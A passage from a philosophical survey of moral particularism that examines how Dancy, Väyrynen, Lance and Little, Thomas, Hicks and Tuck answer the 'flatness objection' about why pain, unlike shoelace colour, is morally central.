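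I do not think this answers the collapse argument, in which E was never part of the reason. Shoelace colour's enabler is not part of the reason either. To save default reasons, Dancy has to separate absent defeaters from enablers, but he conflates them in the encyclopedia entry. His own example of an enabling condition is that my promise was not made under duress, which is surely the absence of a defeater. By that usage, a promise needs a local enabler and so is not a default reason, although promising is one of the features that critics most want particularists to treat as central.

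The collapse argument shows that the difference between absent defeaters and enablers cannot lie in the pattern of cases in which a feature counts, because both descriptions fit that pattern. It does not prove that the two are the same. The wording does not settle the matter either, since "undeserved" sounds like the lack of something and "innocent" like the presence of something, but they apply to many of the same victims. With the puck and the sledge, we know from physics which kind of motion needs a push to keep it going, and Dancy needs a comparable basis for distinguishing reasons. He could say that the difference between pain and shoelace colour is basic, and Kirchin would allow this, since he thinks particularists need not explain where defaults come from. But then the talk of switches only restates the difference that critics asked about.

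### What default reasons imply about how often a feature counts

Väyrynen made a different objection before McKeever and Ridge published theirs. He grants that some considerations are reasons unless something undermines them, but argues that this implies nothing about how often they are in fact reasons.

He argues mainly against Cullity, who thinks that presumptive reasons are enough to give us a reason in most circumstances, because most circumstances are uncomplicated. Väyrynen compares "promises give reasons to keep them" with sentences such as "birds fly", which would still be true if most birds were penguins or had clipped wings. Likewise, it is true that turtles live to an old age, although most die in infancy on the way to the sea. Such sentences describe what holds when nothing interferes, and leave open how often something does.

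Väyrynen then describes a "Nasty World", where people are sadistic and deceitful and habitually trick or force one another into making promises. Most promises there give nobody a reason to keep them. Väyrynen thinks that having promised is still a reason in that world unless something undermines it, and that a good person who knew the facts would treat it as one. A feature can therefore be a default reason even if it fails to be a reason in most cases. Nor does the default entitle anyone who hears of a promise to presume that the promiser has a reason to keep it, since in a Nasty World that presumption would usually be false.

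If Väyrynen is right, how often a feature matters depends partly on how often its defeaters occur, which we cannot learn from a theory of reasons. He thinks Crisp was not entirely fair to say that particularists should be surprised at how certain considerations dominate our moral thinking. Likewise, he thinks his fellow generalists should not claim that our basic reasons never in fact change their valence, because whether they do depends on what the world happens to be like.

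Kirchin, by contrast, thinks that the default of a feature like kindness explains why it often matters and why it normally counts in the same direction. But he also accepts that a feature with a default could fail to count in its usual way in most cases. The default therefore cannot fully explain why kindness counts so often. Part of the explanation must be that we rarely meet cases like wiping a torturer's brow, where kindness does not count in its usual way.

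Väyrynen also objects to the idea that any feature is a reason by default. In his own generalist theory, a promise is a reason because keeping it serves some value, such as fidelity. Its being a reason depends on that value as well as on the absence of defeaters, so it is not a reason by default. He also imagines a world in which people have evolved into excellent lie detectors. A lie would deceive nobody there, so there would arguably be no basis for counting it against an act. Lying might then count against an act by default only in worlds somewhat like ours. Dancy claims that there is nothing to explain when a default reason counts as usual, but Väyrynen suspects that familiar cases seem to need no explanation just because they are familiar.

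He would rather drop the word "default" and speak of defeasible reasons, meaning reasons that something could undermine. That may be a better name for his idea, but it would not help a particularist answer the flatness objection. As McKeever and Ridge point out, if shoelace colour is ever a reason, it is defeasible too, and if anything more so than pain.

### How default reasons fare with the four demands

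Default reasons do not explain why pain matters so often. Dancy would have to add that the conditions that stop pain from counting are rare in our world. They probably are, but then pain could matter more often than shoelace colour even if neither counted by default.

The idea of default reasons does much better at meeting the demand that shoelace colour, unlike pain, should need a special explanation when it counts. Dancy defines default reasons in almost exactly these terms. But his definition requires us to distinguish enablers from absent defeaters without already assuming that pain is central, and neither the counterfactual definition nor the argument about guarantees gives us a way to do so.

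If there is such a difference, and it lies in the nature of pain, then default reasons also meet the fairer version of the demand for necessity. Pain would keep its special standing in every possible world, even those where something nearly always defeats it. Väyrynen's example of the lie detectors suggests that this may not be true of lying, so Dancy might be able to say this about only some of the features his critics regard as central.

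Dancy can account for part of what a wise person knows. According to Lacewing, Dancy thinks a competent judge knows the sorts of difference a feature can make, and that nobody can fully put this knowledge into words. Someone who knows that promises give reasons by default knows something about promises, not just about how they have turned out in the past. But she could know this in a Nasty World and still go wrong there by presuming that a promise she heard about was worth keeping. To judge well the cases she actually meets, she also has to know roughly how common the defeaters are, which is again statistical knowledge.

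## Lance and Little's reply that moral generalisations hold in privileged conditions

Dancy tries to distinguish pain from shoelace colour by looking at each feature on its own. Mark Lance and Margaret Little look instead at the generalisations people use to understand moral cases. Like Dancy, they are holists about pain and lying, and they doubt that any useful list covers all the exceptions. But they think that "lying counts against an act" is true and explains why particular lies are wrong. They call it a defeasible generalisation, one that explains its instances despite having exceptions. In their view, no such generalisation holds for shoelace colour.

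Lance and Little set out the idea in 2004 in a paper mostly about knowledge, then applied it to ethics in several papers up to 2008. In the first paper, they distinguish radicals, who are happy to do without law-like generalisations, from moderates, who keep them but rethink what they are like. They side with the moderates because they think a subject without such generalisations would leave us very little to understand.

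### Why moral explanation needs generalisations

Lance and Little (2006), in *Defending Moral Particularism*, argue against the view that a perceptive person simply sees fairness or cruelty in a situation, as a trained eye sees balance in a painting. A dab of paint in a certain place can help make up one painting's balance, but it has no special connection with balance in general. If moral judgement worked this way, lies and shoelaces would both be details that sometimes help make an act wrong.

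Lying seems closely connected with wrongness. If you say that an advertisement is wrong because it is a lie, you are committed to thinking that if another advertisement is a lie, that is at least some reason to think it wrong too. Lance and Little think this commitment distinguishes explaining a verdict from pointing out enough details for someone else to see that the verdict is correct. Explanation therefore needs generalisations, and if lying sometimes does not count against an act, some of these generalisations must have exceptions.

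Lance and Little consider several familiar ways to interpret generalisations with exceptions and think none fits these cases. "Fish eggs develop into fish" cannot be a claim about what usually happens, because predators eat most fish eggs. It might be shorthand for a claim that lists every exception, but particularists doubt that anyone could complete the list. Or it might apply only within certain boundaries. We could learn nothing from a moral generalisation of that kind about cases outside its boundaries, whereas someone who understands why pain is normally bad also understands something about the pain of a marathon. Finally, one could follow Ross and hold that lying always counts against an act. Lance and Little accept that some generalisations describe features that always count the same way, but they think pain and lying can count either for or against an act.

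### What makes conditions privileged

Lance and Little interpret "defeasibly, lying counts against an act" to mean that lying counts against an act in privileged conditions. These are the conditions in which a feature has its standard valence, and we understand the exceptions by reference to them. Privileged conditions need not be common.

Lance and Little's main example is soccer. The standard game has eleven players a side, but people also play three against three in the park, and small children play twenty against twenty without a goalkeeper. These games may outnumber the standard kind, and nobody could write down exactly which of them still count as soccer, but we understand them as variations on the eleven-a-side game. In five-a-side soccer, people usually make the goal smaller, because there is so much open space that teams would score too often with a full-sized one. High scores are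 not bad in themselves, as basketball shows, so the smaller goal makes sense only as a way of staying close to standard soccer.

Understanding a defeasible generalisation requires knowing both what happens in privileged conditions and what follows from departing from them in a particular way. Lance and Little insist on the second requirement because, they say, everything outside the privileged conditions would otherwise be a black box.

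Their 2004 paper puts the idea in logical form. They add an operator P to ordinary logic, which they read as "in privileged conditions". "Defeasibly, matches light when struck" becomes:

P(for every match x: x is struck > x lights)

The sign > stands for a subjunctive conditional, "if x were struck, x would light". The whole claim is true if, in every privileged possible world, each match would light if someone struck it. An ordinary "if … then" would not work here, because if every match that someone strikes lights, then so does every match that someone strikes underwater. The subjunctive does not imply this, since a dry match would light if someone struck it but not if someone struck it underwater. So Lance and Little can say both that defeasibly matches light when struck and that defeasibly matches struck underwater do not. In the same way, lying can defeasibly count against an act while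 lying in a game of Diplomacy defeasibly does not.

To work out what would happen underwater, we start from a privileged world and consider the nearest worlds in which the match is wet. The formula shows the structure of the generalisation, but applying it takes judgement, because "nearest" is not a neutral measure of similarity. For example, five-a-side soccer with a small goal is closer to the standard game than five-a-side with a full-sized goal, even though it changes one more thing, and only someone who understands soccer would know this.

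### How exceptions depend on the standard case

Some exceptions are variations on a standard, like five-a-side soccer. Irony is a more complicated example. Someone who says "lovely weather" in a storm means the opposite, and the irony works only because the listener recognises the usual meaning. Irony would still depend on that meaning even if people spoke ironically most of the time. Lance and Little think athletic pain is similar. Running a marathon is a challenge partly because pain is normally something to avoid, so pain can contribute to the achievement only because it is normally bad.

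In other cases, the justification for the exception depends on the standard case. Lying in Diplomacy is morally neutral because the players have agreed to a game that allows it, but their agreement means something only because they made it in a setting where lying counts against an act. We can understand why it is wrong to lie to a friend about money without knowing of any such game, but we cannot justify the lies in Diplomacy without referring to a setting where people owe each other the truth. This asymmetry of understanding is central to Lance and Little's reply to the flatness objection.

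The asymmetry does not require anyone to write down exactly what the players have agreed to. Lance and Little also discuss sadomasochistic practices in which "please stop" need not mean stop. This is acceptable because the participants have sincerely said beforehand that they want to take part. But that earlier statement does not entitle them to ignore everything a partner says, and their understandings change as the practice develops.

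Another kind of exception arises because something has gone wrong, so it gives cause for regret in a way that lying in a game of Diplomacy does not. Lying to a Nazi guard may be honourable, but it would be better if the situation did not make it so. Someone who lived among such guards might rightly tell many lies, but she would not fully understand her situation unless she saw that it was bad.

The guards' world resembles Väyrynen's Nasty World, where most promises give nobody a reason to keep them. Lance and Little can accept such worlds because they distinguish defeasible generalisations from defaults, by which they mean assumptions a person may make until she has evidence against them. At a costume party where everyone must wear a convincing disguise, seeing someone who looks like your friend Jones is a reason to think it is not Jones. You should not assume that the guests are who they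 appear to be, but you know about the disguises only because you could trust appearances on other occasions. Similarly, a wise person can know that lying defeasibly counts against an act without assuming that the next lie she hears will do so.

### Why shoelace colour has no standard valence

Lance and Little allow that shoelace colour can make an act better or worse, or make no difference, but they say it does none of these defeasibly. If red laces counted against an act on one strange occasion, we would not treat all the other days, when laces do not matter, as departures from that occasion or make allowances for the difference. We do treat cases where lying does not count against an act as departures from the cases where it does, and we make allowances for them.

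They add that defeasibly counting against an act is part of what a lie is, just as defeasibly developing into a fish is part of what a fish egg is. This lets them answer Väyrynen's example of people who can detect every lie. They say that nobody would classify stating a falsehood as lying in a society where everyone knew that misleading people was impossible. If that is right, the connection between lying and wrongness holds in every world that contains lies, which meets the fairer version of the demand for necessity. The answer is harder to extend to pain, since whether something hurts does not seem to depend on how a society classifies acts.

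McKeever and Ridge point out a tension in what Lance and Little say about shoelaces. "Particularism and Anti-Theory" states that whenever we count something as a reason, we attribute a defeasible import to it. A page later, it states that shoelace colour has no defeasible import. If both claims are true, shoelace colour is never a reason. Lance and Little could resolve the tension by saying that shoelace colour is defeasibly irrelevant, which would explain why we want further explanation when someone says it matters. But in 2006 they explicitly deny that it is defeasibly indifferent.

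They could instead accept that shoelace colour is never a reason. The 2006 paper comes close to this when it distinguishes features that explain why an act is wrong from features that are only "contingently relevant". Shoelace colour might then be only indirectly relevant. That would answer the flatness objection, but a utilitarian could then accept Little's remark about shoelaces.

### Whether the asymmetry picks out the central features

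McKeever and Ridge find the asymmetry of understanding fascinating and give their own example. On a retributive view of punishment, the pain of a deserved punishment can count in its favour. To understand this, people must see that pain is normally something to avoid. But people who reject retribution still understand why pain normally counts against an act. However, McKeever and Ridge deny that the features with this asymmetry are the central ones.

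They think the Diplomacy example proves too little. To understand why something is not a reason in one case, we always need some idea of how it could be a reason in another. That is true of every reason that can be defeated, so it cannot distinguish lying from shoelace colour. They therefore look for the asymmetry only in features that can count both for and against an act. Deception does not seem to be one of them. The reason to bluff in poker is that it will increase your expected winnings, not that it is deceptive. If deception sometimes counts against an act and otherwise does not count at all, it is a central feature without the asymmetry.

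If particularists are right about sadism, pleasure can count for or against an act, but McKeever and Ridge think it also lacks the asymmetry. To see why a torturer's pleasure makes his act worse, one need only understand that taking pleasure in something is a way of endorsing it, and that nobody should endorse pain. A puritan who believed that pleasure never counts in favour of anything could understand this. McKeever and Ridge also see no grounds for denying that shoelace colour could be an asymmetric reason, if it could be a reason at all.

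Lance and Little have a good answer about deception, because the agreement that makes lying acceptable in the game Diplomacy itself depends on honest speech. This is a stronger claim than the trivial one that lying must be able to count in some other case. It also doesn't hold for every defeated reason. We can explain why there is no reason to wipe a torturer's brow by pointing to the torture, without mentioning any case in which considerateness does count. So there can be an interesting asymmetry between the cases where deception counts against an act and the cases where it doesn't, even if it never counts in favour of one.

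Sadistic pleasure is harder for Lance and Little to explain. They could compare it to lying to the Nazi guard, and say that pleasure changes its valence only because something is already wrong, in this case someone's suffering. Pleasure could then have a standard valence whether or not the puritan recognised it. But McKeever and Ridge also doubt that the central features are those that count in a certain way only when all is morally well. They are not sure, either, that Lance and Little's varieties of privilege belong to a single kind. The more varieties there are, the harder it is to show that shoelace colour could not fit any of them.

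### Dancy's dilemma

Dancy has a different objection to the asymmetry, which McKeever and Ridge quote from *Ethics Without Principles*. If cruelty does not count against an act in some case, we may need to know the rule that cruelty counts against acts to see that the case is exceptional. Dancy thinks this is true but "too little to be interesting", since an exception is by definition an exception to a rule. He says the more ambitious claim, that we need the rule to understand the case at all, demands too much.

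McKeever and Ridge think there is a position between these two, on which we must understand how a feature counts one way before we can understand how it counts the other way, but not the reverse. Their example of retribution suggests that this is sometimes true and not trivial.

Lance and Little can say something similar about Diplomacy. A child who knew only bluffing games could learn that players do not mind being bluffed, but she could not explain why agreeing to play makes the bluffs acceptable. Dancy might reply that the child needs to understand agreement, not a generalisation about lying. Lance and Little think the two are inseparable, because nobody can understand consent without a background in which people normally do not lie. That is plausible for lying, but they would need a separate argument for Dancy's example of cruelty.

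### Why these conditions and not others

McKeever and Ridge also argue that every reason is reliable in some set of possible worlds. Pain reliably counts against acts in worlds where nothing defeats it, and shoelace colour, if it is ever a reason, reliably counts in worlds that contain whatever enables it.

Lance and Little say that the aims of a discipline determine which worlds matter, an idea they take from the philosopher of science Marc Lange. According to one law of biogeography, larger islands have more species. Lange thinks this could be a law even if it would have failed on an Earth that had never had a moon, because biogeographers are not trying to explain what would happen there. McKeever and Ridge reply that we expect moral principles to be necessary truths. They also point out that the difference between pain and shoelaces is supposed to lie within morality. It therefore does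 not help to say that moral theory can ignore the worlds where shoelaces matter, and a utilitarian could dismiss every counterexample in the same way.

Lance and Little think we can use a defeasible generalisation to learn about cases outside the limited set of worlds it describes, though the objection would be decisive if we could not. For example, if we understand how pain makes an assault worse, we have a reason to expect that it can count in favour of an athletic effort, whereas we learn nothing about other worlds from knowing that shoelace colour counts in some strange set of them.

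Lance and Little still have to say why one set of conditions is privileged rather than another. Tsu (2009) presses this point in *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie* ("ceteris paribus" means "other things being equal"). Part of his criticism rests on a misreading. He takes them to believe that lying always counts against an act, but the sentence he quotes describes a view they reject. His counterexample, a Taiwanese card game called Bluffing, is the sort of exception they expect.

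Tsu's stronger objection is that Lance and Little's claim is trivial if privileged conditions are just those in which lying counts against an act. They need an independent way of identifying these conditions, and they appeal to our practical grasp of concepts. People from a flooded Atlantis who understood what matches are would not try to light them at home, but would succeed in lighting them on a visit to the Australian outback. Tsu replies that they would behave the same way if they regarded wet conditions as privileged and the outback as the exception. Similarly, someone could treat the conditions in which lying is right as the privileged ones.

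Lance and Little had considered a version of this worry in 2004. They accepted that if we could recognise privileged conditions only by checking whether the generalisation held, calling them privileged would merely record where it held. They answered that experience gives us a partly independent sense of which conditions are privileged, even if we cannot put it into words. Tsu could fairly ask why that sense is not arbitrary too.

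The asymmetry gives Lance and Little a better answer. The agreement to play Diplomacy depends on honest speech, and not the reverse, so we could not treat the game as the standard and ordinary honesty as the variation. This is the kind of basis Dancy lacked for distinguishing an absent defeater from an enabler. But it works only for features that have the asymmetry, and it is doubtful whether pleasure does.

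### Whether privileged conditions depend on further norms

Strahovnik (2016), in *Defeasibility, norms and exceptions*, grants for the sake of argument that Lance and Little can distinguish central features from peripheral ones, but objects that they rely on more basic norms to do so. They explain the Nazi guard case by saying that nobody owes him the truth, and the case of the game Diplomacy by appealing to consent. Strahovnik thinks these moral explanations invoke norms of honesty, fidelity and justice that seem to have no exceptions. If so, only middle-level norms such as the one against lying are defeasible, and Lance and Little's view becomes a version of Ross's, which derives the duty not to lie from a basic duty of fidelity.

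Lance and Little anticipated this objection and replied that the more abstract features have exceptions too. Sometimes, they say, one must be cruel to be kind. Strahovnik imagines telling a friend a painful truth about her project to spare her worse disappointment later. He argues that the cruelty does not make this right, since it would be wrong if a gentler way would also work, and that it may not be cruelty at all. He seems right about that example, but Lance and Little also mention fidelity to an evil cause, which is harder for him to answer. Loyalty to a gang of murderers does not obviously count in favour of anything, and fidelity is one of the norms that Strahovnik needs to hold without exception.

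Appealing to a more abstract feature, such as cruelty, may not remove the exceptions about pain either. Athletic effort involves no cruelty, which could explain why its pain does not count against it. But Lance and Little point out that pain caused through negligence does count against an act, even though cruelty is absent there too.

Lance and Little also argue that exceptionless higher-level norms would not make the lower-level generalisations redundant. Biologists can use an island's size to make fairly accurate predictions about its species that they could not get from Darwinian theory alone, which does not mention islands. Similarly, "it was a lie" could still explain something that "it was a breach of fidelity" does not. But if Strahovnik is right about the higher norms, lying is central because of its connection with fidelity, and privileged conditions are not the deepest explanation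 of why lying matters.

### Whether this is still particularism

Lance and Little call defeasible moral generalisations laws. For them, a law is roughly a licence to make certain inferences, and a licence can have exceptions. In *Moral Principles Are Not Moral Laws* (2008), Robinson argues that moral principles cannot be generalisations of any kind unless someone shows how generalisations could explain why acts are wrong. If all the coins in my pocket are pennies, that does not explain why any one of them is a penny. Robinson thinks Lance and Little's theory fails to meet this challenge. They can reply that "lying is wrong", unlike the generalisation about the coins, is not a mere regularity, because it also implies what would be the case if someone lied. But permission to infer that an act is wrong does not obviously explain what makes it wrong.

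In 2006 Lance and Little described the core of particularism as the claim that moral considerations change their valence in ways that nobody can usefully codify. They are particularists by that standard, but less clearly so if particularism means that moral judgement does not depend on true principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy says that principles are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need. Lance and Little also mention crutches in their 2004 paper on knowledge, but they deny that generalisations are crutches we can discard once we become wise. Little has also written that mastering moral concepts is mastering defeasible generalisations. If so, nobody could make moral judgements without them.

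Lance and Little could remain particularists in this second sense if a principle had to state its own exceptions, because no defeasible generalisation does. But many generalists do not require that of principles. Strahovnik (2018) classifies theories of defeasible norms as a form of generalism that accepts variable reasons. That description seems better, since Lance and Little answer the flatness objection by appealing to general moral truths that a competent judge has to understand, even if she could never list all their exceptions.

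## Particularists who accept flatness or deny that it follows

Dancy, like Lance and Little, accepts that pain and shoelace colour differ deeply, and he offers a theory to explain the difference. Particularists may not need such a theory. In *Practical Reasoning and Normative Relevance*, Alan Thomas replies to McKeever and Ridge that "the normative landscape is flat" and that this is no objection to particularism.

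### Reasoning that new information can spoil

Thomas's argument depends on a distinction from logic. An inference is monotonic if no extra premise could make it worse. If all whales are mammals and this animal is a whale, then it is a mammal, whatever else we learn about it. Most everyday reasoning is not monotonic. Suppose you promised to return a neighbour's ladder tonight, and conclude that you should. Then you learn that he wants it to break into a house, and the conclusion no longer seems right. Then you learn that the house is his own and he has locked himself out, so you should return the ladder after all. You kept all your earlier premises throughout, but each new fact changed the conclusion they supported.

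Thomas thinks practical reasoning is plausibly abductive, meaning it resembles inference to the best explanation. If you come home to an open window and a missing laptop, the best explanation may be a burglary, until you remember that your sister has a key and needed a computer. Thomas argues that in this kind of reasoning, any piece of information can change how well the evidence supports a conclusion. Even the fact that today is Tuesday could matter, if that is when the cleaner comes and airs the rooms. He concludes that our best account of practical reasoning rightly represents the landscape as flat.

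The word "flat" can mislead. Tuck points out that it suggests a landscape with no moral truths, which fits nihilism better than particularism. Particularists think that far more features can matter than those on Ross's short list. Tuck suggests that their real problem is unlimited texture, and that their landscape is more like a towel than a mirror.

Critics will still say that pain obviously matters and shoelace colour does not. Thomas answers that anyone who is to take part reasonably in a discussion of any subject must have mastered certain truisms about it. "Pain matters" is presumably a moral truism, so someone who failed to grasp it would not really be taking part in a moral discussion. But particularists and generalists both take part in such discussions and can both accept the truisms, so the truisms have no bearing on their dispute. A critic might concede that anything can bear on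 what to do, but insist that specifically moral considerations are a narrower class. Thomas does not think that distinguishing moral from practical reasoning in this way revives the problem.

### Whether Thomas explains the difference or dismisses it

Moral reasoning could be non-monotonic even if the landscape were not flat. Ross believed in a few basic duties that always count the same way, but he could agree that "I promised to be there, so I should go" stops being a good inference once you see a child drowning. According to Hicks, Dancy does not think non-monotonic reasoning proves particularism, because an atomist can accept it too.

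Hicks adds a logical point that also affects Thomas's argument, although she does not direct it at him. Even if every good moral inference could be spoiled by some further fact, it would not follow that every fact could spoil some inference. Similarly, every lock may have a key although most objects are not keys. Thomas needs the stronger claim that arbitrary information can make a difference. Even that claim might not show that shoelaces and pain are on a par. In the burglary example, the fact that it is Tuesday affects the inference only because of the cleaner. Utilitarians accept that shoelaces can be relevant in this indirect way.

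The comparison with evidence has a bigger problem. A missing laptop is evidence of a burglary but doesn't make it true that there was one, whereas the pain a kick causes a stranger is a large part of what makes the kick wrong. In an interview that Tuck quotes, Dancy distinguishes a reason why one shouldn't do something from a reason for believing that one shouldn't, and says that the first is primary. Thomas may well be right that evidence is flat. With the right background knowledge, a footprint or a day of the week could point to a culprit, and without any background knowledge neither would. But the critics are talking about what makes acts wrong, and Thomas would need a further argument to show that this is flat too.

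The truisms also raise again the question Thomas wants to set aside, because we still need to explain why "pain matters" is a truism and "shoelace colour matters" is not. If the truism is a general truth about pain, his position is close to Lance and Little's. If it is only an assumption people make when they discuss morality, it explains why we are surprised when someone cites shoelaces as a reason, but it doesn't show whether we are right to be.

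In the later *Another Particularism*, Thomas (2011) bases a case for particularism on non-monotonic reasoning. He considers the problem that if any fact might change the conclusion, a person has far too much to check before acting, and principles look like the best way to limit the search. His answer relies partly on a default and challenge model of justification, in which someone is entitled to a claim until there is a good reason to question it. Applied to the flatness objection, this could mean that "it would hurt him" stands until somebody challenges it, whereas "his laces are red" needs defending from the start. That would explain why we want further explanation when someone cites shoelaces as a reason. But it gives special standing to the claim about pain, not to pain itself, and we could still ask why that claim has it.

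Thomas now gives generalisations a limited role and accepts that ethics involves hedged principles. He denies only that a principle can contain its own hedge, in the form of a clause meaning "that's it", which Richard Holton had proposed to rule out any further relevant considerations. Thomas thinks practical reasoning ends with the action itself. It is unclear how flat this leaves the moral landscape, since some considerations now seem to start with an advantage.

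### Hicks's minimal particularism

Hicks argues that particularists can deny that the landscape is flat without adding default reasons or defeasible generalisations, though she does not try to show that Thomas is wrong. Dancy and Little exposed themselves to the objection by saying that anything can matter, and she thinks a particularist doesn't have to say that.

She defines a principle as a finite generalisation that links descriptive features to moral ones. According to her minimal particularism, no finite description of a situation could guarantee that a given feature counts for an act, or that it counts against it, so there are no true pro tanto principles. She also holds that no finite description could guarantee that an act is right or that it is wrong, so there are no true absolute principles either. Holism follows, because if even one feature counted the same way in every context,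 there would be a true pro tanto principle about it.

For example, bluffing games seem to be an exception to "lying counts against an act", so we might add "except in games where the players have agreed to it". But one of the players may be a child who agreed without understanding the rules, and then we need another clause. Hicks's particularist thinks this process never stops.

Minimal particularism is a stronger claim than its name suggests, because it applies to every descriptive feature and a single feature that always counted the same way would refute it. Cullity thinks that inflicting suffering for one's own enjoyment is such a feature. Dancy, whose own position allows such exceptions, has conceded that there are probably a few. Hicks sets out minimal particularism only to see whether the flatness objection applies to it, and does not argue that it is true.

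### Why an infinite list can leave shoelaces out

Even if infinitely many facts help to determine how each feature counts, some features may be relevant to nothing. The list of even numbers is infinite but contains no odd ones, and the list of conditions under which lying counts against an act could likewise be infinite without including any about shoelaces. Holism does not imply that shoelaces matter either, since it allows that some features are never reasons. The eight-step argument therefore fails against minimal particularists at the step from their beliefs about holism and principles to the claim that every feature could be relevant.

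Even particularists who accept that claim need not add that every feature could be directly relevant. Hicks argues, against McKeever and Ridge, that particularists and utilitarians can agree that only some features are directly relevant while disagreeing about whether any true principles govern those features. A particularist might think that whether an act involves saying something false is directly relevant only in some contexts, and that saying something false sometimes counts for the act and sometimes against it in those contexts, so no pro tanto principle follows.

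Hicks does not say how many features could be directly relevant, but a short list would contradict her minimal particularism. Suppose that only pain, pleasure and promises could be directly relevant, and that everything else mattered only by affecting these. In a simple case we could then describe all the pain and pleasure an act would cause and all the promises it would break, and this would settle whether the act was wrong. If it was, any other act that fitted the description would be wrong too. However long, the description would be finite, and the minimal particularist denies that any finite description can guarantee that an act is wrong.

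She could avoid this by letting other facts change how pain counts without changing how much pain there is. But if shoelace colour could do that, it would be hard to call its relevance indirect. Otherwise she needs infinitely many directly relevant features. These need not include shoelace colour, but she then cannot agree with generalists who think that only a few things matter in their own right.

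### Whether the restriction on shoelaces is a principle

A particularist can deny that every feature can be directly relevant without ruling out that shoelace colour can be. Hicks recognises this and concludes that particularists can avoid flatness only by restricting which features can be directly relevant. But the claim that shoelace colour is never directly relevant looks like the sort of general moral truth that particularists reject.

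It is not a principle by her definition, because it does not imply that any act is right or wrong or that anything counts for or against an act, so a minimal particularist can accept it without contradiction. This depends on her defining valence as counting for or against. If counting neither way is also a valence, then shoelace colour, considered in its own right, has the same valence everywhere, and we can state this in one short sentence.

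Hicks's main defence is that the restricted view still deserves to be called particularism. She says that only paradigmatic particularists hold it, that McKeever and Ridge meant to attack views of this sort, and that it challenges generalists in the way particularism is supposed to. The challenge to generalists is her best point. If no finite principle is true, utilitarianism is false in its usual forms, even if shoelaces don't matter in their own right. Her claim about who holds the view is more doubtful. Dancy and Little, the particularists she cites, deny or doubt that there are true principles, but neither accepts a restriction on what can matter.

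It is also unclear how a minimal particularist could know that the restriction is true, since "never" covers every possible situation. Utilitarians can infer it from their theory, because if only happiness and suffering matter in themselves, shoelace colour does not. The minimal particularist has an infinite list of directly relevant features and no formula for what is on it. She could rely on the intuition that shoelace colour is too trivial to matter, but particularists often warn against trusting such intuitions in new cases.

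### Pain and pleasure

The restriction does not separate pain from pleasure, since both can be directly relevant. The minimal particularist thinks that each can count for or against an act, so she recognises no deep difference in kind between them. Hicks accepts this consequence and argues that anyone who objects to it is only restating particularism and calling it a problem.

She adds that pain and pleasure can still play different roles in people's lives, and borrows an example from Little. We teach learner drivers never to slam on the brakes, rather than to hit the accelerator whenever they see another car, because we expect them to drive on crowded roads and not in the world of a Mad Max film. For a similar reason, "Lying is wrong" is good advice for a moral novice.

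If that answer is good enough for pain and pleasure, it should also be good enough for pain and shoelaces, whose roles in our lives differ even more. Hicks would then not need to restrict direct relevance at all. If critics are entitled to a deeper answer about shoelaces, she has to explain why they are not entitled to one about pleasure. She can reply that a particularist cannot consistently give pain a fixed valence, but critics need only ask for the kind of standing that Dancy's default reasons were supposed to give it.

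### Tuck on global and local knowledge

Tuck thinks particularists should not concede that shoelace colour or the day of the week can never matter. He argues that the concession would beg the question against them and make them lose an important piece of advice, to look hard at every situation because what matters in it may be surprising. But he also rejects eight attempts to find general truths that would make some features central, including Dancy's and Lance and Little's. He proposes to dissolve the flatness objection instead of solving it.

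He does this by distinguishing global from local knowledge. Someone who knows all of Ross's duties has a map of the moral landscape, while a particularist sees only her immediate surroundings and has to decide where to go from there. Tuck argues that nobody could have such a map, because establishing any general moral truth would require knowing every situation that anyone could ever be in. He also thinks nobody needs one, since every decision is about a particular situation. A person who can tell what matters most in her situation can decide well and explain her decision to others. Tuck thinks this resolves the practical worries behind the objection, such as how anyone could learn morality without principles.

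Tuck then has to explain how people know what matters most in a situation. Comparison with earlier cases is only part of his answer, because it does not explain how anyone gets started. He mainly proposes that we know the weights of reasons by comparing them with other reasons in the same situation. If three men are standing in a room, you can see who is tallest without knowing anyone's height. In the same way, you might see that a stranger's injury matters more than your lunch appointment without first giving each a weight of its own. Tuck thinks atomism would be true if reasons had separate weights that we could carry from case to case and add up. He assumes that we do have reasons, and he regards the question of how we know this as a sceptical problem that generalists share.

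### Whether comparing reasons is enough

In *An Examiner's Report on Peter Tuck's PhD Thesis*, Suikkanen (2025) judges the thesis fit for defence but questions both the argument that nobody could have the map and the proposal that comparison can replace it. Scientists seem justified in accepting some universal principles without knowing every case, and it is not obvious why morality should be different. Ross did not need a complete survey either, since he treated his list of duties as open-ended. Suikkanen also suggests that we might discover that pain is a default reason by thinking about what pain is, without surveying situations.

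Tuck's argument also seems to undermine particularism as he describes it, the view that there are no general moral principles. If nobody can know a general truth about all possible situations, then nobody can know that no moral principle holds in all of them. The argument would then support only suspending judgement about whether there are such principles, which is closer to Dancy's later position.

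Suikkanen points out that the comparison with height fails, because who is tallest depends only on the men's heights, while for a particularist the strength of a reason depends on enablers and defeaters elsewhere in the situation. If your friend threatened you into promising to come to lunch, you cannot discover this just by comparing the promise with the stranger's injury. Comparing them properly requires much more knowledge of the situation, and you may always have missed a defeater.

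You also have to know which facts to compare. Someone looking for the tallest man in a room knows to compare only the men. But there are presumably millions of facts in any situation, and a particularist like Tuck thinks that any of them could be a reason. Suikkanen asks how we pick out the ones that are. This is very close to the original objection. If pain and shoelace colour start out equal in every new situation, it is hard to see why anyone would think to consider the pain first.

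Tuck suggests that stronger and weaker reasons correspond fairly well to central and marginal features, but often they don't. The pain of an injection is a very weak reason against vaccinating a child, but pain is still a central feature. If a kidnapper will release a hostage only to someone wearing red laces, the colour of your laces may matter more than anything else about what you do that day, but that doesn't make it central to morality. So a person could rank all the reasons in front of her correctly and still not know which features are central, which the critics say a wise person knows.

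Tuck could reply that critics cared about the general difference only because they thought good decisions depended on it. That may be true of critics who worry about moral education. But McNaughton and Rawling think that counting morally is part of what it is to be cruel or kind, and they would not withdraw that claim if they learned that people can decide well without it. Suikkanen is also not convinced that the proposal fully removes the worries behind the objection, though he notes that Tuck gives it only about a page and a half. He recommends that particularists take it further with the help of Justin Snedegar's book *Contrastive Reasons*, which develops the idea that reasons are essentially comparative.

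## How generalists explain why some features are central

Generalists seem to have an easy answer to Suikkanen's question of how we pick out the facts that matter. They can say that we start with the features that appear in the true moral principles, which include pain but not shoelace colour. To answer the flatness objection, they must also explain why pain belongs in those principles, because listing the central features doesn't explain what makes them central.

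### Ross's list

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross lists seven kinds of duty: fidelity (keeping promises and not lying), making up for wrongs one has done, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement, and not injuring others. Causing pain falls mainly under the last.

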